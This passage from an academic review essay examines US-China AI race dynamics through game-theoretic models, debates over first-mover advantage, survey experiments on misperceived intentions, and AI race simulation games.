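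Mearsheimer's argument is therefore strongest where a lead is permanent. Political scientists who study shifting power have shown that even well-informed rivals may fight then, because the side falling behind cannot rely on the other's promises once the balance has changed. The most extreme such shift would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

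## Models of an AI race and the advantage of moving first

Unlike ordinary arms-race models, models of an AI race include the danger that a hurried developer will lose control of what it builds, with disastrous results for every competitor. Whether this danger restrains the rivals depends on the payoffs the modeller assumes, especially how much the winner gains and how much the loser suffers.

### Cutting corners to win

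*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus the level of enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

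Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. At an enmity of 1 the follower would do so, because it gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the follower can't gain by undercutting it. At an enmity of 1 the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4 it can stop at 0.5, and at 0.2 or less it can take every precaution.

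*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information can each raise the danger. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows either capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. When capabilities can range from 0 to 2, teams without this information take no risks, while informed teams face a 42 percent chance of disaster. Information can add risk because teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut in safety will decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing expects such a cut to change the winner only rarely.

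No team in this model misreads another's intentions, so none of the risk-taking comes from such mistakes. But enmity depends partly on what a team expects a rival to do if it wins, and real teams could be wrong about that. In the example, if the follower assumes an enmity of 1 when the evidence supports 0.4, correcting the error lets the leader reduce the risk from 80 to 50 percent, provided the leader knows of the change. The follower's opinion of the leader matters here, rather than the leader's opinion of the follower, because the leader cuts corners only as much as it must to stay ahead.

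In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states competing to field a powerful and dangerous military technology. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. They also found that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to sacrifice safety when they learn that they are close. Openness about capabilities can therefore help or harm, even if the states already understand each other's aims.

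Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, spending on safety can also increase the overall risk in their model, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

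### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The more pessimistic view is that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine this possibility in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND model as including the returns that states earn before AGI arrives, as well as beliefs about AGI's costs and timing. A state that pauses gives up those early returns, including commercial products and military tools, so restraint can leave it worse off even if AGI never arrives. In a true prisoner's dilemma, states would race just as much if they understood each other's intentions correctly, though better estimates of costs and timing might change the payoffs.

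In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue, for three reasons, that these assumptions make racing self-defeating.

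- War. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. If it can steal the leader's work instead, it has less reason to attack, but the leader loses its lead.
- Loss of control. A system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces could also overwhelm its developer. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
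- Concentrated power. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well, so an American victory might end the democracy that it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in nine. Two states would race only if they were extremely suspicious of each other, and correcting both sides' beliefs would end almost any race between them.

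This optimistic result depends on two assumptions. The first is that both states are security seekers, which settles the question of intentions in advance. A greedy state that valued sole possession of superintelligence at 11 would race even if it fully trusted its rival. The second is that holding back while the rival races is only slightly worse than mutual racing. But Katzke and Futerman write elsewhere that being at an adversary's mercy is a worst-case outcome for a state. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs that its rival will also hold back rises from 11 to 86 percent.

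Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a security seeker would build superintelligence. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds, but would stop if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent. The 20 percent estimate depends on both China's intentions and its capabilities, so an error in it would be only partly about intentions.

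### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to pause or race. They vary the harm from losing control and ask when each state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", which runs from 0 to 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be much larger than 1. Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but a pausing state can still win in their equations, so their "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

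For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they illustrate, their formulas give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races even if it is certain that the other will pause.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if it is certain that the other will race.
- If *C* is between these values, each state wants to do what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this the "Trust" world.

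Beliefs about a rival matter only in the middle range of *C*, and how much they matter varies greatly within it. When *C* is 2, a state will pause only if it is at least 79 percent confident that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 20 percent when *C* is 5 and to 3 percent when *C* is 8. A moderate, well-founded doubt is therefore enough to keep the race going near the bottom of the range, but only a gross misjudgement could keep it going near the top.

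The middle range shrinks as one state pulls ahead, and it disappears once the frontrunner would have more than about a 79 percent chance of winning if both states followed the same policy. If that chance is 88 percent and *C* is 2, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope. Neither would choose differently if it understood the other's intentions better. In this model, correcting beliefs about intentions can stop a race only between fairly close rivals.

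Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the middle range for equal rivals to about 0.8 to 2.2, so states become willing to pause at a much lower cost of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But the same number in their equations also determines how reliably the more capable state wins, so it resembles what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness.

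Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are probably rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence of concern but weak evidence that governments fear losing control more than losing to a rival. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

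| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Uncertainty or information | Result | Racing that accurate beliefs about intentions would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A rival's victory is costly | Teams' capabilities | Enmity and information can raise the danger | None as written; some if the follower exaggerates the enmity |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Better performance at the expense of safety helps a state win | States' capabilities | Decisive races are usually more dangerous | None through the information studied, which concerns capabilities |
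| Abraham, Kavner and Moon | AI pays returns before AGI arrives | Costs and timing of AGI | Racing pays whatever the rival does, if the game is a prisoner's dilemma | None in that case |
| Katzke and Futerman | States seek only safety, and racing endangers all of them | Whether the rival will hold back | Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable | Nearly all |
| Roussel and colleagues | Catastrophe can cost more than victory is worth | Who would win | Depends on *C*, the winner's advantage and the gap between the rivals | Potentially all in the "Trust" world, none elsewhere |

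### Would the first mover dominate?

These models differ most on what the winner gets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that a modest lead soon becomes a huge one. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology easily defeated a large Iraqi army. Katzke and Futerman quote his prediction that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also wants the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment.

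According to Katzke and Futerman, the argument depends on two assumptions. The increase in military power has to be sudden, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one. Superintelligence also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also treats a monopoly on superintelligence as a grave threat, but relies on deterrence to prevent one. In Hatz's summary, each power's ability to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure could discourage both from trying to dominate alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their proposal follows the deterrence model because it tries to make a bid for dominance fail, whatever the motive.

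If such a threat lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 in the general theory's payoffs, a state that would always have raced holds back once it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will too. Deterrence of this strength still depends on trust, which would otherwise have made no difference to the state's choice. If sabotage also lowers the value of mutual racing from 1 to −1, restraint becomes the better choice whatever the state believes. However, preparations to disable a rival's data centres look much like preparations for war, so a frightened rival may respond as the spiral model predicts.

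The political scientist James Fearon rejects the premise that the first mover would dominate. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence against the weapons that survived.

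For a first strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. Even a very capable AI would struggle to reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could deploy more decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Cyberattacks on those systems would probably disable them only temporarily.

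Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder, because a state could smuggle nuclear weapons into the enemy's country or send them by sea instead of using missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion. If the United States can't overthrow that government with its overwhelming wealth and conventional force, an economic boom from AGI wouldn't allow it to overthrow China's.

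Fearon's case depends mainly on the defender's options and the impossibility of a full test, so rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself refute it. A sudden enough leap would weaken it by leaving the defender less time to adapt. He also concedes that if AI made a first strike even somewhat more promising, states might respond with costly and dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons mostly protect vital interests, so AI could still give a state a serious, though not decisive, advantage in other conflicts. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

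Espionage is another reason to doubt that a lead would last. Spies gave the Soviet Union key information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, infers that rival AI teams would remain close behind even with security like that at Los Alamos. Katzke and Futerman note that a state could close much of the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Tighter security might slow leaks, but it could also deter talented researchers and concentrate the project in fewer places, where it would be easier to attack.

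A rival may not want to come first. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the pioneering work and then putting the technology to better use. Research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity supports this possibility, because spreading such a technology through an economy can matter more than inventing it. But their evidence is about slow transformations, so it is less relevant to Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI improves itself faster than a follower can copy it.

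AI could favour attackers or defenders even when both sides have it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that in some contests, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. With few troops, for instance, a defender can't cover a long border, so invaders find gaps, but these close as both armies grow.

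Software security can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If the chance is 10 percent, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 at 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about 1 at 99 percent. Better AI on both sides could therefore create a temporary period of danger. Leaders who extrapolated from that period would overestimate the lasting advantage of attack. The calculation would not apply if only one side had the better AI.

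### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Even if AI favours defenders, a state may fear its rival's AI because it can't tell what the rival will use it for. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that this uncertainty intensifies competition between the United States and China. The same chips, data and general-purpose models can serve a bank or an army, so civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish.

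Kot adds that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips worries American officials much less than China's progress does. He argues that foreigners are more suspicious of a country when its government can easily direct private companies and when its civilian and military industries work closely together. Under Xi Jinping, China has strengthened the Communist Party's influence over business and pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian technology for defence. Kot cites a study of Chinese military AI purchases in 2020, in which private technology companies made up about 61 percent of the known suppliers.

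To test the argument, Kot compared changes in China's economy with changes in American export controls since the 1950s. In the Mao era, when the state ran almost everything, the United States imposed a total embargo for two decades. As China reformed, the United States relaxed its controls and began to separate civilian buyers from military ones. The 1996 rules, for example, let American companies sell computers to China without a licence up to a limit that was three and a half times as high for civilian users as for military users. Under Xi, American officials have increasingly abandoned the distinction. The October 2022 controls restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

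Kot also collected data on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply freely. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations listed for supporting military uses rose from 132 to 712. That increase accounted for about two-thirds of all new Chinese entries.

The timing fits Kot's theory, but general suspicion of China could explain it too. A government that already sees China as an enemy will restrict trade and be quicker to regard Chinese companies as arms of the state. In the 1980s, when the United States wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, it sold China torpedoes and equipment for making artillery ammunition, so it hardly mattered which buyers were civilian. Separating the explanations would require two periods with equal hostility but different levels of distinguishability. Kot acknowledges the problem and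 says such periods may not exist. He also studied only American perceptions, although China has long regarded American civilian and military technology as closely linked.

He argues that Western observers in the 1990s exaggerated how independent Chinese companies had become, so some of the later tightening corrected misplaced trust. American officials can also be too suspicious. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi took legal action, though some analysts thought the Pentagon was protecting secret evidence rather than admitting a mistake. Where the evidence can't show what a chip or a model is for, the remaining fear is a reasonable response to uncertainty.

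Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful that outsiders could recognise the most dangerous projects. They expect a superintelligence project to be distinct from civilian AI and the wider economy, which would make an agreement easier to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, consider civilian and military AI so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on visible differences between the two, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks for military systems. For now, Vaynman and Volpe's description seems closer to reality, since frontier companies sell general-purpose models for civilian use and increasingly accept military work.

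### Mistaken beliefs about the first-mover advantage

Governments act on the advantage they expect from moving first, whether or not it exists. Mueller argues that even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a leader who fears that a rival will soon be capable of one may preventively attack the rival's AI projects.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a belief can determine whether rivals race. Suppose two rivals are equal, and losing control would be as bad for them as a safe victory would be good, so that *C* is 1. If the winner's advantage is 1, both race however much they trust each other. At 0.6, each pauses if it is more than about 66 percent confident that the other will. At 0.2, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Two governments that believed the advantage was 1 when it was 0.2 would therefore race only because of that mistake.

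This race would not count towards the misperception component, which covers only beliefs about intentions. The governments would need better evidence about the technology to end it, such as realistic studies of whether AI could find submarines or break into nuclear command systems. They could also reduce the real advantage by making their deterrents harder to attack. If the advantage really is 1, better evidence would not end the race, and could start one between governments that had underestimated the advantage.

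Nobody yet knows how large the advantage of moving first would be, so some disagreement about it is reasonable. Sarah Kreps thinks this long period of ambiguity is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race could make states safer by giving them a shared understanding of the technology. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees speed as the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's remedy would work best if the technology gave the leader little military advantage, but if the advantage proved decisive, a shared understanding would give both sides a stronger reason to race.

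Mistakes about technology can also produce mistakes about intentions. An American official who believes that superintelligence will bring dominance may assume that Chinese leaders believe it too, and so see an ordinary data centre as part of a bid for dominance. But Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to follow, and might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. If he is right, the official has misread China's intentions by misjudging what its leaders expect from AI, an error that does belong to the misperception component. To correct it, the official would have to find out what Chinese leaders think the technology can do.

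## Experiments, simulations and surveys on reading a rival's intentions

The formal models show what happens if rivals misread each other. To test whether people actually do, political scientists use survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups of respondents different information or instructions and compare the answers. Most of the relevant experiments are about general rivalry between the United States and China, so they apply to the AI race only if people think about it in a similar way to the general rivalry.

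### American and Chinese respondents

Jervis described a failure of empathy in leaders, who don't realise how their own defensive moves look to the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, looked for the same failure in the public by running matching experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of it in both countries, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents.

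They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the rival's point of view. This "perspective-taking" changed which policies respondents preferred, often towards escalation. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, notes that the direction depended on what people already believed about the adversary. A likely reason is that the exercise supplies no new facts. An American who thinks China wants to dominate Asia will imagine the thoughts of a government with that aim, and may come away more alarmed.

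Perspective-taking is therefore different from correcting a belief, and the experiment can't show how respondents would react to accurate information about the rival. It also can't show which respondents were mistaken, because nobody knows either government's motives well enough to judge whether the answers were correct.

Matching samples do allow a limited inference. In 1961 the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, reported that Soviet citizens' distorted picture of America was much like Americans' picture of them. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) sees the same "mirror image" in how the United States and China now describe each other. If each public calls its own country defensive and the other aggressive, they disagree about both countries, so at least two of the four judgements are wrong.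 But if both countries are in fact aggressive, each public is wrong only about itself, and correcting that mistake would give neither side a reason to trust the other.

In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) prompted American and Chinese respondents, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, to think about things that should make a rival seem less threatening: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's precautions alarm the other. None of the prompts readily reduced the sense of threat. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to free people from the security dilemma by explaining it to them. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's two variables, because reading about distinguishable weapons is a much smaller change than living in a world that has them.

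Other results are more hopeful. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyses American and Chinese experimental data to study the South China Sea dispute, and finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Only a small part of the reduction came from people understanding the security dilemma better. Nationalism consistently increased support for escalation, most strongly among people who attributed hostile motives to the rival. These findings need not contradict Kertzer, Brutger and Quek. If perspective-taking softens the views of 60 respondents in 100 and hardens those of the other 40 by the same amount, average support for escalation still falls.

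In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Casler and Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons, after prompting some of them to consider the view of China's or India's leader. According to Landau-Wells, the prompt raised support for cooperation only among people with particular party loyalties. A negotiator who wanted to build support for an AI agreement this way would have to know who would respond well and who would respond badly.

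### Why misreadings persist

People who try to understand someone's fears can still get them wrong, even when nobody is hiding anything. Landau-Wells divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group explained why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous by rating nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other group guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. This let Landau-Wells compare the guesses with real answers, which researchers who study rival governments can rarely do.

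People who also considered the issue dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't were right less often than random guessing would have been, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They were apparently trying, but misunderstood the other person. Agreeing that the issue was dangerous mattered more than sharing a party or ideology, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help.

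All these respondents were Americans judging other Americans. If the pattern extends to governments, officials who see their own country's AI programme as harmless will be among the worst at understanding why it frightens a rival, even if they sincerely try.

Abbe reviews habits of mind that make it harder to understand a rival's intentions. Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and neglect circumstances, while East Asians usually consider a wider range of causes. An American official with this habit might attribute a new Chinese chip factory to ambition and overlook the export controls that made China want its own supply. People also differ in their "need for closure", the desire to settle on an answer quickly and not reopen it. Fatigue and time pressure, both common among officials in a crisis, increase this need.

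Abbe describes a laboratory experiment that found a large cultural difference. A "director" asked participants to move objects around a grid that the director could only partly see. About 65 percent of the Americans moved a wrong object or had to ask what the director meant, compared with only one Chinese participant. Another study found similar biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the difference may depend on the task. Working out which objects someone can see is also very different from judging a government's motives. In Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's experiment, Chinese respondents showed more security-dilemma thinking than Americans, which suggests that skill at the grid task doesn't carry over. Abbe reports that Chinese observers judge the United States more negatively than Americans judge China, though American views may also be growing more negative.

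Because imagining the rival's view can backfire, Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means gathering evidence that could prove one's assumptions wrong.

People in a hurry seem to favour the deterrence model whatever the rival is like. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, combines an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of what American foreign-policy officials wrote and said during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. It found that people favour standing firm and hitting back when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. Firmness is sometimes correct, but if hurried people choose it against frightened and greedy rivals alike, they are not basing their policy on evidence about the rival.

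Caleb Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threat. In an American experiment, rising power produced a greater sense of threat than declining power did. Pomeroy found a similar pattern in the US government's published diplomatic records from the Cold War. When officials expressed a stronger sense of American power, they tended to see more danger from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, and their language suggested more intuitive thinking. The documents alone can't establish which caused which, but the experiment supports Pomeroy's reading. If he is right, a larger American lead in AI would not necessarily make Americans feel safer or more willing to slow down.

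Signals can also fail to have their intended effect. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports laboratory games in which players with strong resolve often paid to show it, but their opponents didn't back down as the players expected.

### From the public to officials

Ordinary citizens don't decide how fast a country builds AI, and they have nothing at stake when they answer a survey. However, Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups differed less than political scientists generally assume. Many differences in attitudes came from elites' basic characteristics, such as their social make-up, rather than from their expertise.

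Group discussion doesn't reliably remove these errors either. Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large group experiments on biases that tend to make people hawkish, including reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because a rival made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did no better than uniform ones. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then changed it less in response to new information. Resolve is different from aggressive intent, but a cabinet that is slow to revise its estimate of one may also be slow to revise its estimate of the other. The groups in these experiments had neither intelligence reports nor years of experience with the same counterpart, so real governments could do better or worse.

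Experiments on individuals also leave out the possibility that government officials may not say what they think. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign-policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. They found a variety of opinion, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", a pressure to sound tougher on China, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Talk of a race can also be politically useful. An analyst told Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that mentioning China helps to get things done in Washington.

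A Chinese analyst who reads only what these professionals publish would overestimate their hostility, even after weighing it sensibly. The error would be smaller if American experts spoke more freely. However, their private moderation matters only if it affects policy. If the pressure that keeps experts from speaking freely also leads officials to vote for and carry out tougher measures, the analyst will have predicted the American government's behaviour correctly despite misjudging the officials' opinions.

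The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, from the period of the Obama administration's "rebalance to Asia", covered elites and the public in both countries. Most respondents were not hawkish or adversarial towards the other country, but American and Chinese elites disagreed about how the world's power should be distributed. Knowing each other's answers would not have removed this conflict of aims. The survey predates the present AI contest, so it can't show how large the conflict is now.

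### Opinion on the AI race

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes an experiment in which Americans read different messages about the AI race before saying whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. Most of the messages made little difference, but a warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. It also made respondents more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible.

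This suggests that people can change their minds about racing without changing their view of China. A warning about the dangers of a race lowers the payoff people assign to racing, such as the −4 for a mutual race in the earlier worked example, but doesn't change their estimate of the rival's intentions. The experiment, however, was run before ChatGPT, when few respondents would have had much experience of AI, and the effect of reading one short message is weak evidence of how opinion responds to years of news and speeches.

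Recent American polls show that the public values leadership in AI but would give up some of it for stricter rules. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, respondents rated its importance from 0 to 10, and men and older people gave higher ratings. When Change Research asked voters to choose in April 2026 (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*), most preferred stricter rules for AI even if the lead might pass to China, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from another poll, but a coalition of artists' organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned that poll.

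The findings are compatible, because a person can rate leadership at 9 out of 10 and safety at 10. They also depend on the question, since people could rate leadership highly on RAND's scale without giving anything up for it, while Change Research's question presented a tradeoff. Neither result shows how much of the support for leadership comes from fear of China's intentions. To measure that, researchers would have to give half of their respondents accurate information about what Chinese leaders want from AI and compare the two halves' support for speed, regulation and agreements. None of the experiments described here did so.

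The American and Chinese publics both support regulating AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. An American who assumed that the Chinese public wanted unrestrained AI would therefore be wrong. But "regulation" can mean safety tests to one respondent and censorship to another. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because the state controls it, and that this silence isn't consent. Chinese answers may partly reflect what people feel safe saying, and Chinese leaders are less bound by public opinion than American leaders are.

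Pollsters often ask about capabilities and trust. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, based on a June 2026 survey, covers views on how important it is for the United States to lead and which country is more advanced. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of them a clear majority thought China was ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Respondents' trust in China was not correspondingly high. Beliefs about who is ahead are not part of the misperception component.

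Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that geopolitical rivalry shaped which organisations people trusted to govern AI. People who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation were more trusting of many organisations, including those of rival countries. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits could narrow the gap in trust. The survey can't show whether this would work, because people who are already trusting may be readier to support cooperation. Low trust in a rival may also be justified.

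Paired surveys are a better way to measure misperception. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) used seven of them, covering 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, to compare what elites thought the public wanted with what the public said it wanted. Elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes. If American elites misjudge their own public, whose opinions pollsters constantly publish, they could easily misjudge the Chinese.

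The same method would work for AI. Researchers would ask officials or experts in each country what they want from AI, ask their counterparts to guess the answers, and compare the two. The polls above don't make that comparison, so they don't measure how badly the two sides misread each other. Even this method would measure only stated aims, and officials have reasons to misrepresent their real ones.

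### AI race games

Simulations let researchers watch people respond to rivals over several rounds instead of answering a single question. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some of this secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with dice.

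The players included university students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 sessions had some players who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Even so, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over an immediate safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every session.

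Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Governments raced through their companies in most games, and directly in a large minority. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan and led it to seize the island's chip factories. A few games ended with nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most of these frequencies only in words, so they give no overall rate of escalation.

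They think losing sides attacked because a rival's transformative AI looked like a threat to their survival, so they now consider an agreement that guarantees the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments critical to a good outcome. Such an agreement would address the fear of what the winner could do later, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to stop a winner from breaking its promise.

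The sessions are poor evidence about how often real governments would fight. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results. They had documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions and otherwise relied heavily on memory. They deliberately made AI progress fast, and they describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. Teams also had victory conditions, so some of their greed came from the rules. Players faced no real consequences if they destroyed the world in the game.

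The game's portrayal of China mostly reflects what Western players think of China. Of the 35 sessions held in person, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States, and none was in China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that a confident portrayal can be inaccurate, and they noticed that even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

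The report on the games describes what teams did rather than what they believed about each other's aims, so it can't show which fears were justified. But the behaviour it describes suggests that much of the suspicion was justified. In most games, teams acted underhandedly while publicly condemning others. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each team privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. A team that expected cheating would therefore usually have been right, and more accurate beliefs would not have made it more willing to hold back.

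## Past arms races checked against archives opened later

For some older arms races, historians can now read at least part of the rival governments' files and check whether each had good reason to fear the other. Surveys and games can't show this for today's governments, whose files are still closed. The best-documented cases are few and famous, often because somebody made a spectacular mistake, so they are a poor guide to how often governments misjudge each other. They are more useful for studying what governments did once they learned the truth.

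### The missile gap

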